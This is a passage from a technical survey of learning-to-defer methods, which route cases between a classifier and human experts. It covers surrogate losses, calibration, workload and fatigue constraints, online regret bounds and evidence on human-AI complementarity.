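All the shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the expert's chance of being right is higher than the probability of the most likely class. This is the optimal deferral rule.

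For example, suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 70% of the time on such cases. Dividing these four numbers by their sum, 1.7, gives shares of 0.353, 0.176 and 0.059 for the classes and 0.412 for "defer", so the system defers. If the expert were right 50% of the time, the shares would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.067 and 0.333, and the system would answer with the first class.

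The surrogate is therefore consistent, meaning that minimising it produces the best possible division of cases between the model and the expert, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. This guarantee assumes a fixed distribution, so new cases must resemble the training records and the expert must keep answering as before. If a hospital replaces its scanner, or the radiologist whose answers are in the records leaves, the guarantee no longer holds until the hospital has collected new records and trained the system again. Unlike a regret theorem, consistency also places no limit on the errors a system makes in operation while it is still learning. Mozannar and Sontag also prove a bound for finite samples with two classes, but it applies to a system that minimises the error rate directly, and it too assumes a fixed distribution.

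They tested the surrogate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of the classes perfectly and guessed at random on the others. With 2,000 training images, the surrogate gave a system accuracy of 70.12%, compared with 62.33% for training the two models separately. With all 50,000 training images, the average lead across experts of varying strength was only about one percentage point. Much of the benefit of joint training thus seems to come from using data more efficiently, since it trains one network instead of two.

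A system can also be highly accurate overall and still treat groups unequally. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used tweets labeled for hate speech and offensive language, and a simulated expert who was equally accurate whether or not a tweet was in African-American English. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher when they were in African-American English than when they were not. For the expert, the gap was 3 points. When they trained the two models separately and combined them, the gap grew to 44.9 points, and their own surrogate did not reduce it significantly. A fair expert evidently does not guarantee a fair system, because the router also affects whose tweets go to the expert and whose go to the classifier.

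### Scores that overstate the expert

A doctor who receives a deferred case may want to know how likely the system thinks she is to get it right. In principle, the surrogate provides this number. Since $p_\perp = a/(1+a)$ at the minimum, the expert's accuracy is

$$a = \frac{p_\perp}{1 - p_\perp}.$$

In the example above, 0.412 divided by 0.588 gives the correct value, 0.7. But the formula gives a valid probability only if $p_\perp$ is at most one half, and a softmax doesn't enforce that limit. If a trained network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, the formula puts the expert's accuracy at 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 150%.

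In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert for CIFAR-10 who was right on 75% of the images in five classes and 20% in the other five. The classifier's estimates implied an expert accuracy above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. This is compatible with consistency, which describes only the exact minimum of the loss. The routing may still be correct, because it depends only on which share is largest, but the estimates are useless for telling anyone how risky a deferred case is.

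Their repair replaces the softmax with separate yes-or-no questions. For each class, the network estimates the probability that this class is correct, and for "defer" it estimates the probability that the expert is right. Each score passes through its own logistic function, $s_i = 1/(1 + e^{-g_i})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss adds up the usual log losses for the separate questions:

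$$L_{\text{OvA}} = -\log s_y - \sum_{i \neq y} \log(1 - s_i) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\log s_\perp - \mathbf{1}[m \neq y]\log(1 - s_\perp).$$

When the loss is minimized, the scores in the example are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7. The system makes the same decision as before, and the last score is the expert's accuracy, with no conversion needed. Verma and Nalisnick prove that this one-vs-all loss is also consistent.

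In the CIFAR-10 test, the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.01% with the one-vs-all loss and 7.58% with the softmax, even with the softmax estimates capped at 100%. On a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions, with a simulated expert who was right 74% of the time, the one-vs-all estimates of the expert's error were also much closer to the actual error. System accuracy did not fall. The drawback is that the class scores no longer have to sum to 1, so only the probability of the top class has a clear meaning.

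### When the model is too simple

The consistency results so far assume a model that can represent any function, but developers often use far simpler ones. Linear models, which separate cases with a single flat boundary, need fewer labels and work well on features from a large pretrained network. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that both the softmax surrogate and the one-vs-all loss can fail badly for such models, even when some linear classifier and linear router would together make no errors.

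Suppose patients fall into two groups. In the first, the diagnosis follows a complicated pattern that the expert always recognizes correctly. In the second, a straight line separates the sick from the healthy. If another straight line separates the two groups, the perfect solution is to defer the first group to the expert and fit the classifier to the second.

The softmax surrogate penalises this solution. When the expert is right, the loss is $-\log p_y - \log p_\perp$, which is lowest, at about 1.4, when the correct class and deferral each get a share of 50%. Giving deferral 99% and the correct class 1% raises the loss to about 4.6. The loss thus pushes the classifier to learn the diagnoses of patients it will never have to decide about. A large network can learn both groups, but a linear classifier that adjusts to fit the complicated group makes mistakes on the other one.

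What a developer wants here is realizable consistency: if some classifier and router within the chosen class of models make no errors, minimising the surrogate within that class should find an error-free pair. Mozannar and Sontag had already defined this property for deferral. They showed that the smoothed loss of Madras and colleagues has it, despite lacking ordinary consistency. Mozannar and colleagues propose a different surrogate,

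$$L_{\text{RS}} = -2\log\big(p_y + \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,p_\perp\big).$$

When the expert is right, the system can put all its probability on the correct class, put it all on "defer", or split it between the two without penalty.

Realizable consistency follows from comparing the loss with and without errors. When the system makes an error, some wrong option has the largest share, so the quantity inside the logarithm is at most 2/3 and the loss is at least 0.81. If an error-free pair exists, multiplying all its scores by a large constant pushes the shares towards 0 and 1, and the loss falls towards zero. A system that minimises the loss must therefore have a loss of zero, which means it makes no errors. The argument requires that scaling a model's scores gives another model in the same class, which is true of linear models and many neural networks.

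Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. Without deferral, an error-free linear classifier is easy to find when one exists. The new surrogate does not contradict the theorem because it is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck before reaching the minimum, though it did not in their tests on data where an error-free linear pair existed.

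The linear problem can also be written as an integer program, which commercial software can solve exactly for datasets of moderate size. On 1,000 synthetic cases where the best possible pair had an error rate of 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best older method 21.4%.

### How the methods compare

Mozannar and colleagues then compared seven methods on twelve tasks. The table gives the system accuracy of five methods on six of the tasks. "Separate models" compares the classifier's confidence with that of a separate model of the expert. "Model confidence only" defers whenever the classifier's confidence is low, without modelling the expert.

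| Task | Softmax surrogate | One-vs-all | Realizable surrogate | Separate models | Model confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, error-free linear pair exists | 89.1% | 91.8% | 97.9% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 78.5% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 62.1% | 74.7% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Hate speech | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
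| Photographs with heavy noise | 70.7% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

The realizable surrogate has a clear lead on the synthetic task, which meets the assumptions of its theorem. But nine of the twelve tasks used real human answers, and on eight of those nine the five methods were within two percentage points of each other. Deferring on the model's confidence alone came first on four of the nine, although it ignores what the expert is good at. This may be because people and models often find the same cases hard, or because the human answers contained too little regular structure for a router to learn.

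The benchmark version of the realizable surrogate mixes in ordinary cross-entropy, in a proportion tuned on held-out data. This helps the classifier learn from cases that go to the expert, but the guarantee no longer holds. Mozannar and colleagues advise starting with separate models, which are simple and often do well. They recommend the realizable surrogate when accuracy matters most, especially if the model is small. All the human answers came from existing records, so the benchmark does not test whether people would benefit from working with such a system.

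They left open whether the realizable surrogate is also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is and placed it in a larger family of losses. One of these losses, which uses $1 - p$ in place of $-\log p$, is consistent in both senses even when deferral carries other costs, such as a fee for the expert's time.

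Their results also quantify consistency by bounding the system's excess error. For the logarithmic loss without the factor of 2, and with a fully flexible model, this error is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best, training must bring the surrogate loss within 0.00005 of its minimum. The actual excess error may be smaller than the bound, but a small surrogate loss alone is weak evidence that the system routes cases well.

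In Mao, Mohri and Zhong's experiments on hate speech, COMPAS and a version of CIFAR-10 with human labels, six losses gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other on each dataset, but differed far more in how often the classifier deferred. On hate speech, the classifier kept 45% of cases with the softmax surrogate and 59% with the one-vs-all loss, with accuracies of 91.6% and 92.2%. When methods are this close in accuracy, it may be better to choose between them by how much work they leave for the expert.

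### Several experts

A system may have several experts to choose from, such as a hospital's radiologists or a company's models at different prices. One-stage training extends the earlier idea by adding one "defer" option per expert and training the classifier and router together. Two-stage training keeps an existing predictor unchanged, counts it as one of the experts and trains only the router. This suits a large model that would be expensive to retrain, but the predictor can no longer specialise in the cases that the others find hard.

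With two experts whose costs on a case are $c_1$ and $c_2$, a two-stage router with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ can minimise

$$c_1 \log\big(1 + e^{r_1 - r_2}\big) + c_2 \log\big(1 + e^{r_2 - r_1}\big).$$

The first term grows as the router favours expert 1 more strongly, in proportion to that expert's cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove that this loss has both ordinary and realizable consistency. For three or more experts, their two-stage result on realizable consistency requires that at most one expert is right on any case. This condition is demanding because two competent radiologists will usually both be right about the same scan.

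Earlier one-stage losses for several experts lacked realizable consistency. The loss that Mao and colleagues recommend has both realizable and ordinary consistency, and it does not need the condition about a single correct expert. If the costs only count errors, the loss simplifies to 1 minus the total share given to the correct class and to every expert who was right.

They tested it with two simulated experts, each perfect on a different 30% of the classes. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, its accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 95.8% and 95.9% for two earlier losses. But it sent 73% of the images to the experts, while the earlier losses sent 21% and 35%. If the experts were people, the small gain in accuracy would not be worth the extra work. The experiment included no penalty for deferral, so training did not discourage it.

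Adding experts can also make training harder, even when the surrogate is consistent. The natural extension of the softmax surrogate adds a reward for every expert who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* shows that a case that six of eight experts got right therefore counts seven times as much as in ordinary classification. Such cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and gives less weight to the borderline cases where routing matters.

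Redundant experts also bring the scores closer together. In the earlier example, "defer" led the top class by 0.059. With five identical experts who are each right 70% of the time, the denominator grows from 1.7 to 4.5 and the lead shrinks to 0.022, although the best decision is the same.

A 2026 fix rewards only the highest-scoring of the correct experts. This removes the extra weight, but training then lowers the scores of the other correct experts. An expert whose score starts slightly lower may never catch up, and the router can stop choosing a specialist in a rare condition. The loss that Mao and colleagues recommend avoids both problems. However, at its minimum it puts the whole share on the best option, so its scores show which expert to choose but not how reliable that expert is.

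*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* proposes estimating the class probabilities separately from the probability that each expert is right. It uses a softmax for the classes, since exactly one of them is correct, and a separate logistic score for each expert, since any number of experts can be right. An error in one expert's score then doesn't directly affect the others. In tests on two image datasets and one of forest cover types, this was the only method compared that stayed stable as the number of experts grew, and it outperformed a classifier working alone on all three.

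### Choosing what the expert sees

The methods so far assume that each expert's information is fixed. In practice, someone can often order another test or look up a document before the expert decides, though this takes time or money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* has the router choose both an expert and a source of advice, or no advice, for each case before seeing what the advice contains.

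The best rule finds the way to use each expert that gives the lowest total of expected errors and fees, then picks the expert with the lowest total. Suppose expert A is wrong 20% of the time alone and 8% with a lab report, while expert B is wrong 15% of the time alone and 14% with the report. B is the better choice if no report is available. But if the report can be ordered for a fee of 0.05, A's total with it is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, which is lower than B's 0.15 alone, so the router should order the report and send the case to A.

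The paper proves that an obvious way to train such a router, multiplying a training loss for choosing the expert by one for choosing the advice, can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose expert 1 has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 has a loss of 0.20 either way. The right choice is expert 1 without advice. With exponential training losses, the product method compares twice the geometric mean of each expert's two losses, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. It picks expert 2 because expert 1's high loss with advice counts against it, even though nobody would use that option.

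Training on all pairs of experts and sources as separate options is consistent, but it uses data poorly if most records lack the paid advice. The paper's alternative starts from one expert working without advice, whose errors are known for every record. The system learns how often this reference expert fails, and how often each pair of expert and source fails both when the reference expert succeeds and when the reference expert fails. If the reference expert fails on 20% of similar cases, and a pair fails on 10% of cases when the reference expert succeeds and 60% when the reference expert fails, the pair's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Records without paid advice still improve the estimate of the reference expert's error rate, which is used to estimate every pair's error rate.

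The tests used models as experts. On a fact-checking task with three language models and four ways of retrieving passages, the average cost per case, counting errors and fees, was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for training on all pairs. On a fraud-detection task, it was 0.253, compared with 0.258. The way a developer spent a limited budget for advice made a similar difference. With 8,000 paid observations on the fraud data, buying all four sources for 2,000 records gave a cost of 0.263, while spreading the purchases over more records lowered it to 0.256.

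## Deferral with few human labels, limited expert time and changing experts

The training methods described so far need an expert's answer for every recorded case, and they treat the expert as always free and equally accurate all day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why real workplaces rarely meet these conditions, using online shopping fraud as an example. A model screens thousands of purchases a day, and human analysts review only the hardest few, perhaps 5%, so most purchases never get an analyst's answer. If the system declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. The analysts also have limited time, and fraudsters change their methods in response to the system.

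### Few labels and limited capacity

A company with 10,000 purchases a day would have analysts' answers for about 500 of them. These are not a random sample, because an existing system usually sends analysts the cases on which the model is least confident. Mozannar and Sontag suggested filling in the missing answers with a model of the expert. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the reviewed cases differ systematically from the rest, since the expert model would have to infer how analysts treat routine purchases from how they treat difficult ones. The sample is biased again whenever the company retrains, because a deferral system collects no human answers on the cases it decides itself. The sample would also shrink if every analyst had to answer every reviewed case, since a team of ten that could cover 500 purchases a day would then cover only 50.

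Leitão and colleagues recommend two-stage training, with the classifier first and the router second. This removes the need for a human answer on every case. It also avoids a problem with joint training, where the classifier specialises in the cases it keeps and is unreliable on the others. Such a classifier cannot take over when analysts are away or give them a useful score as advice.

Limited capacity also changes the best assignment. The deferral rule picks the best decision-maker for each case separately, so if one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, it sends her every deferred case. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones, Ben is right on 90% and 60%, and each has time for one case. If the easy case arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the hard one, and the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. Giving Ana the hard case and Ben the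 easy one lowers it to 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The router can find this assignment only by evaluating both cases together.

Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, have built methods that do this. Alves, Sampaio and Leitão (2023) released *FiFAR*, a dataset of bank-account fraud with the answers of 50 synthetic analysts, who differ in their biases and in which features of a case influence them. They used it to compare assignment methods in 300 scenarios that limited the analysts' workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) then combined a training method for limited human answers with an optimiser that assigns all the cases together. The paper shows that the training method gives the best possible deferral when capacity is unlimited. The objective is to minimise the cost of errors rather than their number, because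 missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer do different amounts of harm.

### Cases unlike the training data

The deferral rule compares how likely the model and the expert are to be right. Both estimates come from past data, and a new kind of fraud can make both wrong. If the model gives a purchase a 97% chance of being legitimate, and the system expects an analyst to be right 80% of the time, the rule leaves the case with the model. But neither estimate is reliable if the training data contained nothing similar.

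Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should switch between deferral policies depending on how uncertain it is. Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same title describes two methods. The first lowers the model's confidence where training data were sparse, then applies the usual deferral rule. The second uses conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of plausible labels, to check whether each case resembles past data. It applies the deferral rule to cases that do and sends the rest straight to a human, without comparing expected accuracy. In both methods, an optimiser then fits the assignments to the analysts' workloads.

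Pearson tested the methods on fraud data with synthetic analysts, adding different amounts of noise to imitate a changing environment. Both methods had lower error costs than the best existing ones, particularly in the changed environments, and the later paper also reports better calibration. Random noise is probably an easier test than fraudsters who study the system and adapt to it. The second method also assumes that people do better than the model on unfamiliar cases, which experiments with synthetic analysts cannot confirm. A sudden change also produces many unfamiliar cases at once, when analysts have the least time to spare.

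The same problem arises in medicine when a model moves to a new hospital. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) note that a deferral rule based on the model's uncertainty does not have to be learned from a particular training distribution, which might make it more robust than a learned router. If so, that is another reason not to dismiss the simple confidence-based rules that did well in the benchmark of Mozannar and colleagues.

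### Outcomes that depend on the action

A lender who charges a customer 10% interest never learns how the customer would have responded to 15%. The lender's records contain each action and its reward, but no correct label to train on. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) train a router and an algorithmic policy together from such records.

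Training them requires estimating what the algorithm would have earned on past cases. The standard technique is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each observed reward by the probability that the human would take that action. Suppose lenders offered loans at 10% to 80 of 100 similar applicants and at 15% to the other 20, and the average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.5 and 0.7. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so together they represent all 100 applicants, and an algorithm that always offers 15% has an estimated value of 0.7. The lenders' own average reward was observed directly, so it needs no weighting. It is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Based on these figures, the router should send such applicants to the algorithm.

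The estimate depends on only 20 people, however, and it is biased if the lenders picked them for reasons that the records leave out, such as how they sounded on the telephone. If the lenders had offered all 100 applicants 10%, no estimate would be possible. Gao and colleagues treat such consistency as a sign that the humans know what they are doing, and use it to guide the system. This is sensible where experts agree for good reasons, but it would also preserve a shared prejudice. Gao and colleagues too send cases unlike the historical data to a human, and they identify these cases with a detector trained to recognise familiar inputs.

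In tests on partly synthetic data and on recorded responses from real people, the humans and the algorithm together earned more than either did alone. Leitão and colleagues note that an earlier version of the method still needed a human decision for every training case. Old records often meet this condition because people made all the decisions, but records from the running system will not.

The problem is especially hard to solve in fraud detection, because no one finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. As a partial remedy, Leitão and colleagues mention comparing how much fraud decision-makers let through when they decline the same share of payments. If two analysts with similar caseloads each decline 5% of purchases, and fraud later turns up in 0.2% of one analyst's cases and 0.4% of the other's, the first is doing better. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments,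 records whether each simulated payment was fraudulent, even if the system blocked it, so researchers can measure errors that a real bank would never see.

### Experts who get tired

A radiologist whose case appears in the medical literature made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a router, FALCON, that takes such fatigue into account. They simulate a person whose accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls. After $\rho$ cases, accuracy is

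$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\rho_1}\right)^2 & \text{up to the peak at } \rho_1, \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_2)}} & \text{after it.} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_0$, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy, $\rho_2$ is the point halfway down the decline, and $k$ sets its steepness. In one of the paper's example curves, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. In a session of 200 cases, it peaks after 5 cases and is still about 94% after 60, but falls to 72.5% after 100 and about 50% after 150.

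Each deferral now makes the person slightly less reliable on later cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore model the session as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds limits on a running total. The state consists of the current image and the number of cases the person has already handled. The router chooses "AI" or "human" and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The count goes up by one only when the person decides. The constraint keeps the share of deferred cases within a range, which is 55% to 65% for a coverage of about 40%. During training, one penalty grows whenever the router defers more than the upper limit, and another grows whenever it defers less than the lower limit.

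On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the classifier alone was right 65% of the time. On the example curve, the person's accuracy falls below that after about 108 cases, but a router with a fixed rule would keep deferring to them.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue, on CIFAR-100, microscope images of colon tissue and mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. They report that FALCON was the most accurate at every level of coverage on all four datasets. Averaged over all levels, it beat the best other method by 3.0 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by between 0.9 and 1.5 points on the other three. The original two-network approach of Madras and colleagues did relatively well when the person handled few cases and poorly when they handled many. Giving an ordinary router a memory of earlier cases, without the new training method, also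 helped only at high coverage and made results worse at low coverage.

The advantage depended on how quickly the simulated person tired. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over coverage levels. The first two columns of figures are for methods trained on a wide range of fatigue curves, and the last two are for methods trained on the specific pattern in the test.

| Simulated person | FALCON, range of curves | Best other method, range of curves | FALCON, specific pattern | Best other method, specific pattern |
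|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.7% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.2% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 71.7% | 67.5% | 72.4% | 67.4% |

When the person hardly tired and training used that specific fatigue pattern, FALCON's lead was less than one point. In that setting, sharing the work between the person and the classifier was also no better than having the better of the two work alone, presumably because the person was far more accurate throughout.

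All the experts were simulated. In the most realistic test, Zhang and colleagues took a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, and applied it to the colon images. FALCON was again the best method. But the simulated expert tires at the same rate on easy and hard images, never recovers during a session and makes errors at random, regardless of the image. A good router tends to send people only the difficult scans, which may tire a real radiologist faster.

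### Learning whom to trust during operation

Fatigue curves and past records describe experts in advance, but a system can also learn about its experts while it works. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that receives one case per round, along with a list of the experts on duty, and either answers or picks one of them. It then learns only whether that choice was right, which is called bandit feedback. The experts' accuracy may drift, and the list may change every round. The system's mistakes while learning count toward its regret, which is measured against the best fixed linear rule for scoring the options, chosen in hindsight.

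The system usually takes the option with the highest score. With a small probability $\gamma$ it chooses at random among all the available options, because otherwise it might never detect that an expert it had stopped choosing has improved. It divides each observation by the probability of the choice that produced it, as in the lending example, to correct for how rarely it chooses some options. Rare choices therefore get large weights, which makes the estimates noisy.

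The regret rate comes from balancing these two effects. Over $T$ rounds, random choices add about $\gamma T$ to the regret. The noise from the weights adds about $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$, which rises as random choices become rarer. The two terms are equal when $\gamma = T^{-1/3}$, and each is then $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that means choosing at random 1% of the time, and each source adds about 10,000 to the regret, ignoring constants. The actual algorithm lowers $\gamma$ gradually and has the same overall rate.

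General methods for such problems can achieve $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 in this example, but they become too slow when there are many possible rules to compare. The efficient algorithm avoids this problem but has the higher rate. Its bound also grows with the 3/2 power of the total number of classes and experts, and with a limit on the size of the scoring weights. With four classes, three experts and the weight limit that the paper shows to be sufficient, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, and so guarantees nothing, until about 2.2 million rounds.

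Dang and colleagues improve the rate to $\sqrt{T}$ under the extra assumption that the best option in every round has a share of at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 99.9% for a million rounds. An option's share is its score divided by the total of all scores, where a class's score is its probability and an expert's score is 1 minus their expected cost. The class probabilities add up to 1 and an expert's score is at most 1, so no expert's share can exceed one half. The assumption can therefore hold only if one class is almost certainly correct and the experts on duty are almost always wrong, or cost nearly as much as an error. This means the faster rate applies when there is no reason to defer. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical low-noise case and do not claim that their experiments meet it.

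The main experiment used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. At first, each expert knew two categories perfectly and guessed on the rest, and the categories they knew changed over time. The system mostly chose experts who were right, and its accuracy rose during the run. It updated the scores with a different rule from the one in the theorem, so the results do not test the bound directly. In another experiment, which used recorded human labels for photographs, the system was more accurate than a rule based on the model's confidence.

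Learning whether even one choice was right can take a lot of work, since somebody has to check the answer. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) routes prompts among several language models when the system can have only $m$ responses rated. The system requests ratings at regular intervals, each time for the past prompt that would reduce its uncertainty the most. If each request rates the responses of all the models to a prompt, the bound on regret over $T$ rounds is of order $dT/\sqrt{m}$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a prompt. Halving the bound on average regret per round therefore takes four times as many ratings. If each request covers only the model that answered, the bound is higher by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ models. For a fixed number of ratings, the bound on total regret grows linearly with $T$.

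### Waiting for a busy expert

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system whose only source of correct answers is an expert who works through a queue of deferred queries. A language model answers each query several times, and the system uses the share of answers that agree as a confidence level when choosing whether to return the answer or defer the query. The system receives feedback on whether the answer was right only for deferred queries, and only once the expert reaches them.

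If the system knew how accurate the model was at each confidence level, it would compare the expected losses from returning the model's answer and from deferring to an expert. Returning the answer has an expected loss equal to the probability of an error times the loss an error causes. Deferring incurs the expert's fee plus the loss from the waiting that the extra query adds, including its effect on later queries. The best policy is therefore to return the answer when the model's accuracy is above a threshold, which falls as the queue gets longer.

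In a small example, the query is the last of the day, so it cannot delay later ones. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. In each round, the expert has a 50% chance of finishing one query.

| Queries already in the queue | Average wait in rounds | Cost of deferring | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28 | 72% |
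| 2 | 5 | 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 | 60% |
| 5 | 11 | 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58 | 42% |

If the model is right 65% of the time at this confidence level, returning its answer has an expected loss of 0.35. The system should defer when the queue is empty and return the answer when two or more queries are waiting. Earlier in the day, the expected loss from deferring can only be higher, because the extra query may also delay later ones.

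Regret is the extra cost of not knowing these accuracies in advance. Saketos and colleagues prove that it splits into a sum over rounds:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\right].$$

$\Delta_t$ is zero if the system makes the best choice for the current queue, and otherwise the difference between the two costs. In the example, returning the answer when the queue is empty adds 0.35 − 0.28 = 0.07, and deferring with five queries waiting adds 0.58 − 0.35 = 0.23. A bad decision may lengthen the queue for many rounds, but the cost of deferring already includes that effect. The system therefore only has to learn whether each accuracy is above or below the threshold.

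Using the average accuracy seen so far can leave the system stuck with a wrong estimate. If the first three reviewed answers at the 65% level all happen to be right, which has a 27% chance, the estimate is 100%. The system then returns every answer at this level without review, so it never corrects the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy compatible with the evidence. Before any reviews, they assume the model is always wrong. In a run of 100,000 queries, three correct answers out of three raise the assumed accuracy only to about 1%, and it takes 43 correct answers in a row to exceed 72%, the highest threshold in the table. The system therefore defers often at first, but less often when the queue is long.

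With $K$ confidence levels, regret grows at most as $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 21 levels and 100,000 queries, this is about 1,450. If every accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from the thresholds, regret is also of order $K \log T / \gamma$, which grows much more slowly with $T$. With $\gamma$ at 5 percentage points, though, the second bound is smaller only after roughly two million queries, ignoring constants. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have substantially better rates. The system has much less to learn than in the setting of Dang and colleagues, where the rate is $T^{2/3}$, because it needs only one number per confidence level and the expert is always right.

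They tested the algorithm with small Qwen language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using the answer key as the expert. On the medical questions, agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A simple system that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the algorithm's best version on these questions, but it was competitive on the mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative. The best version was less cautious than the main one and had as little as a quarter of its regret. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when the expert was slow and none when the expert finished every query before the next arrived.

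### What the online bounds assume

Saketos and colleagues first assume that the system knows how often each confidence level occurs and how fast the expert works. They then show that it can estimate both as it runs without losing the worst-case rate. It is harder to remove their assumptions that the expert never makes a mistake and that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same for the whole run. The bound therefore does not cover an analyst who misjudges cases or fraudsters who change their methods.

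Dang and colleagues allow experts to be wrong and to change, as long as the changes don't depend on what the router does. An expert who loses concentration over a long shift can fit this assumption, but the person in FALCON does not, because their accuracy falls with each case the router sends. Dang and colleagues' bound also requires that a single linear rule be the best possible rule in every round, as measured by the training loss.

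All three regret analyses add up losses of limited size and apply when an error in one round does not prevent the system from continuing in the next. These conditions can hold even when an error is irreversible. A bank may be unable to recall a fraudulent instant payment, but it loses a limited sum and can keep operating, so the total of such losses is still a meaningful measure. Errors that end the run or do permanent damage need the stricter guarantees of Plaut and colleagues.

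## When a human and a model together beat the better of the two

Researchers tested most of the deferral systems described so far on simulated experts, or on answers people had given earlier while working alone. Experiments in which people work with a model have had less encouraging results, but in most of them the person sees the model's suggestion on every case and then makes the decision, whereas deferral divides the cases between the person and the model.

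Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, call these arrangements assistance and delegation, and distinguish both from combination, in which a rule such as a vote merges separate answers. Results about one arrangement may not hold for another. For example, people can trust bad advice too readily only in arrangements where they see the advice.

All three arrangements aim at complementarity, meaning that the human and the model together do better than the better of the two alone. A team can do better than the human alone and still fall short of this, in which case letting the model decide everything would be more accurate.

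### What happens when people receive advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average effects in Hedges' g, which divides the difference in average performance by the standard deviation to make experiments with different measures comparable.

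| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the human was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

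On average, people did much better with AI help than without it, but the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The estimate for creative tasks comes from only 34 effects and could be zero, although it is significantly higher than the estimate for decisions. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

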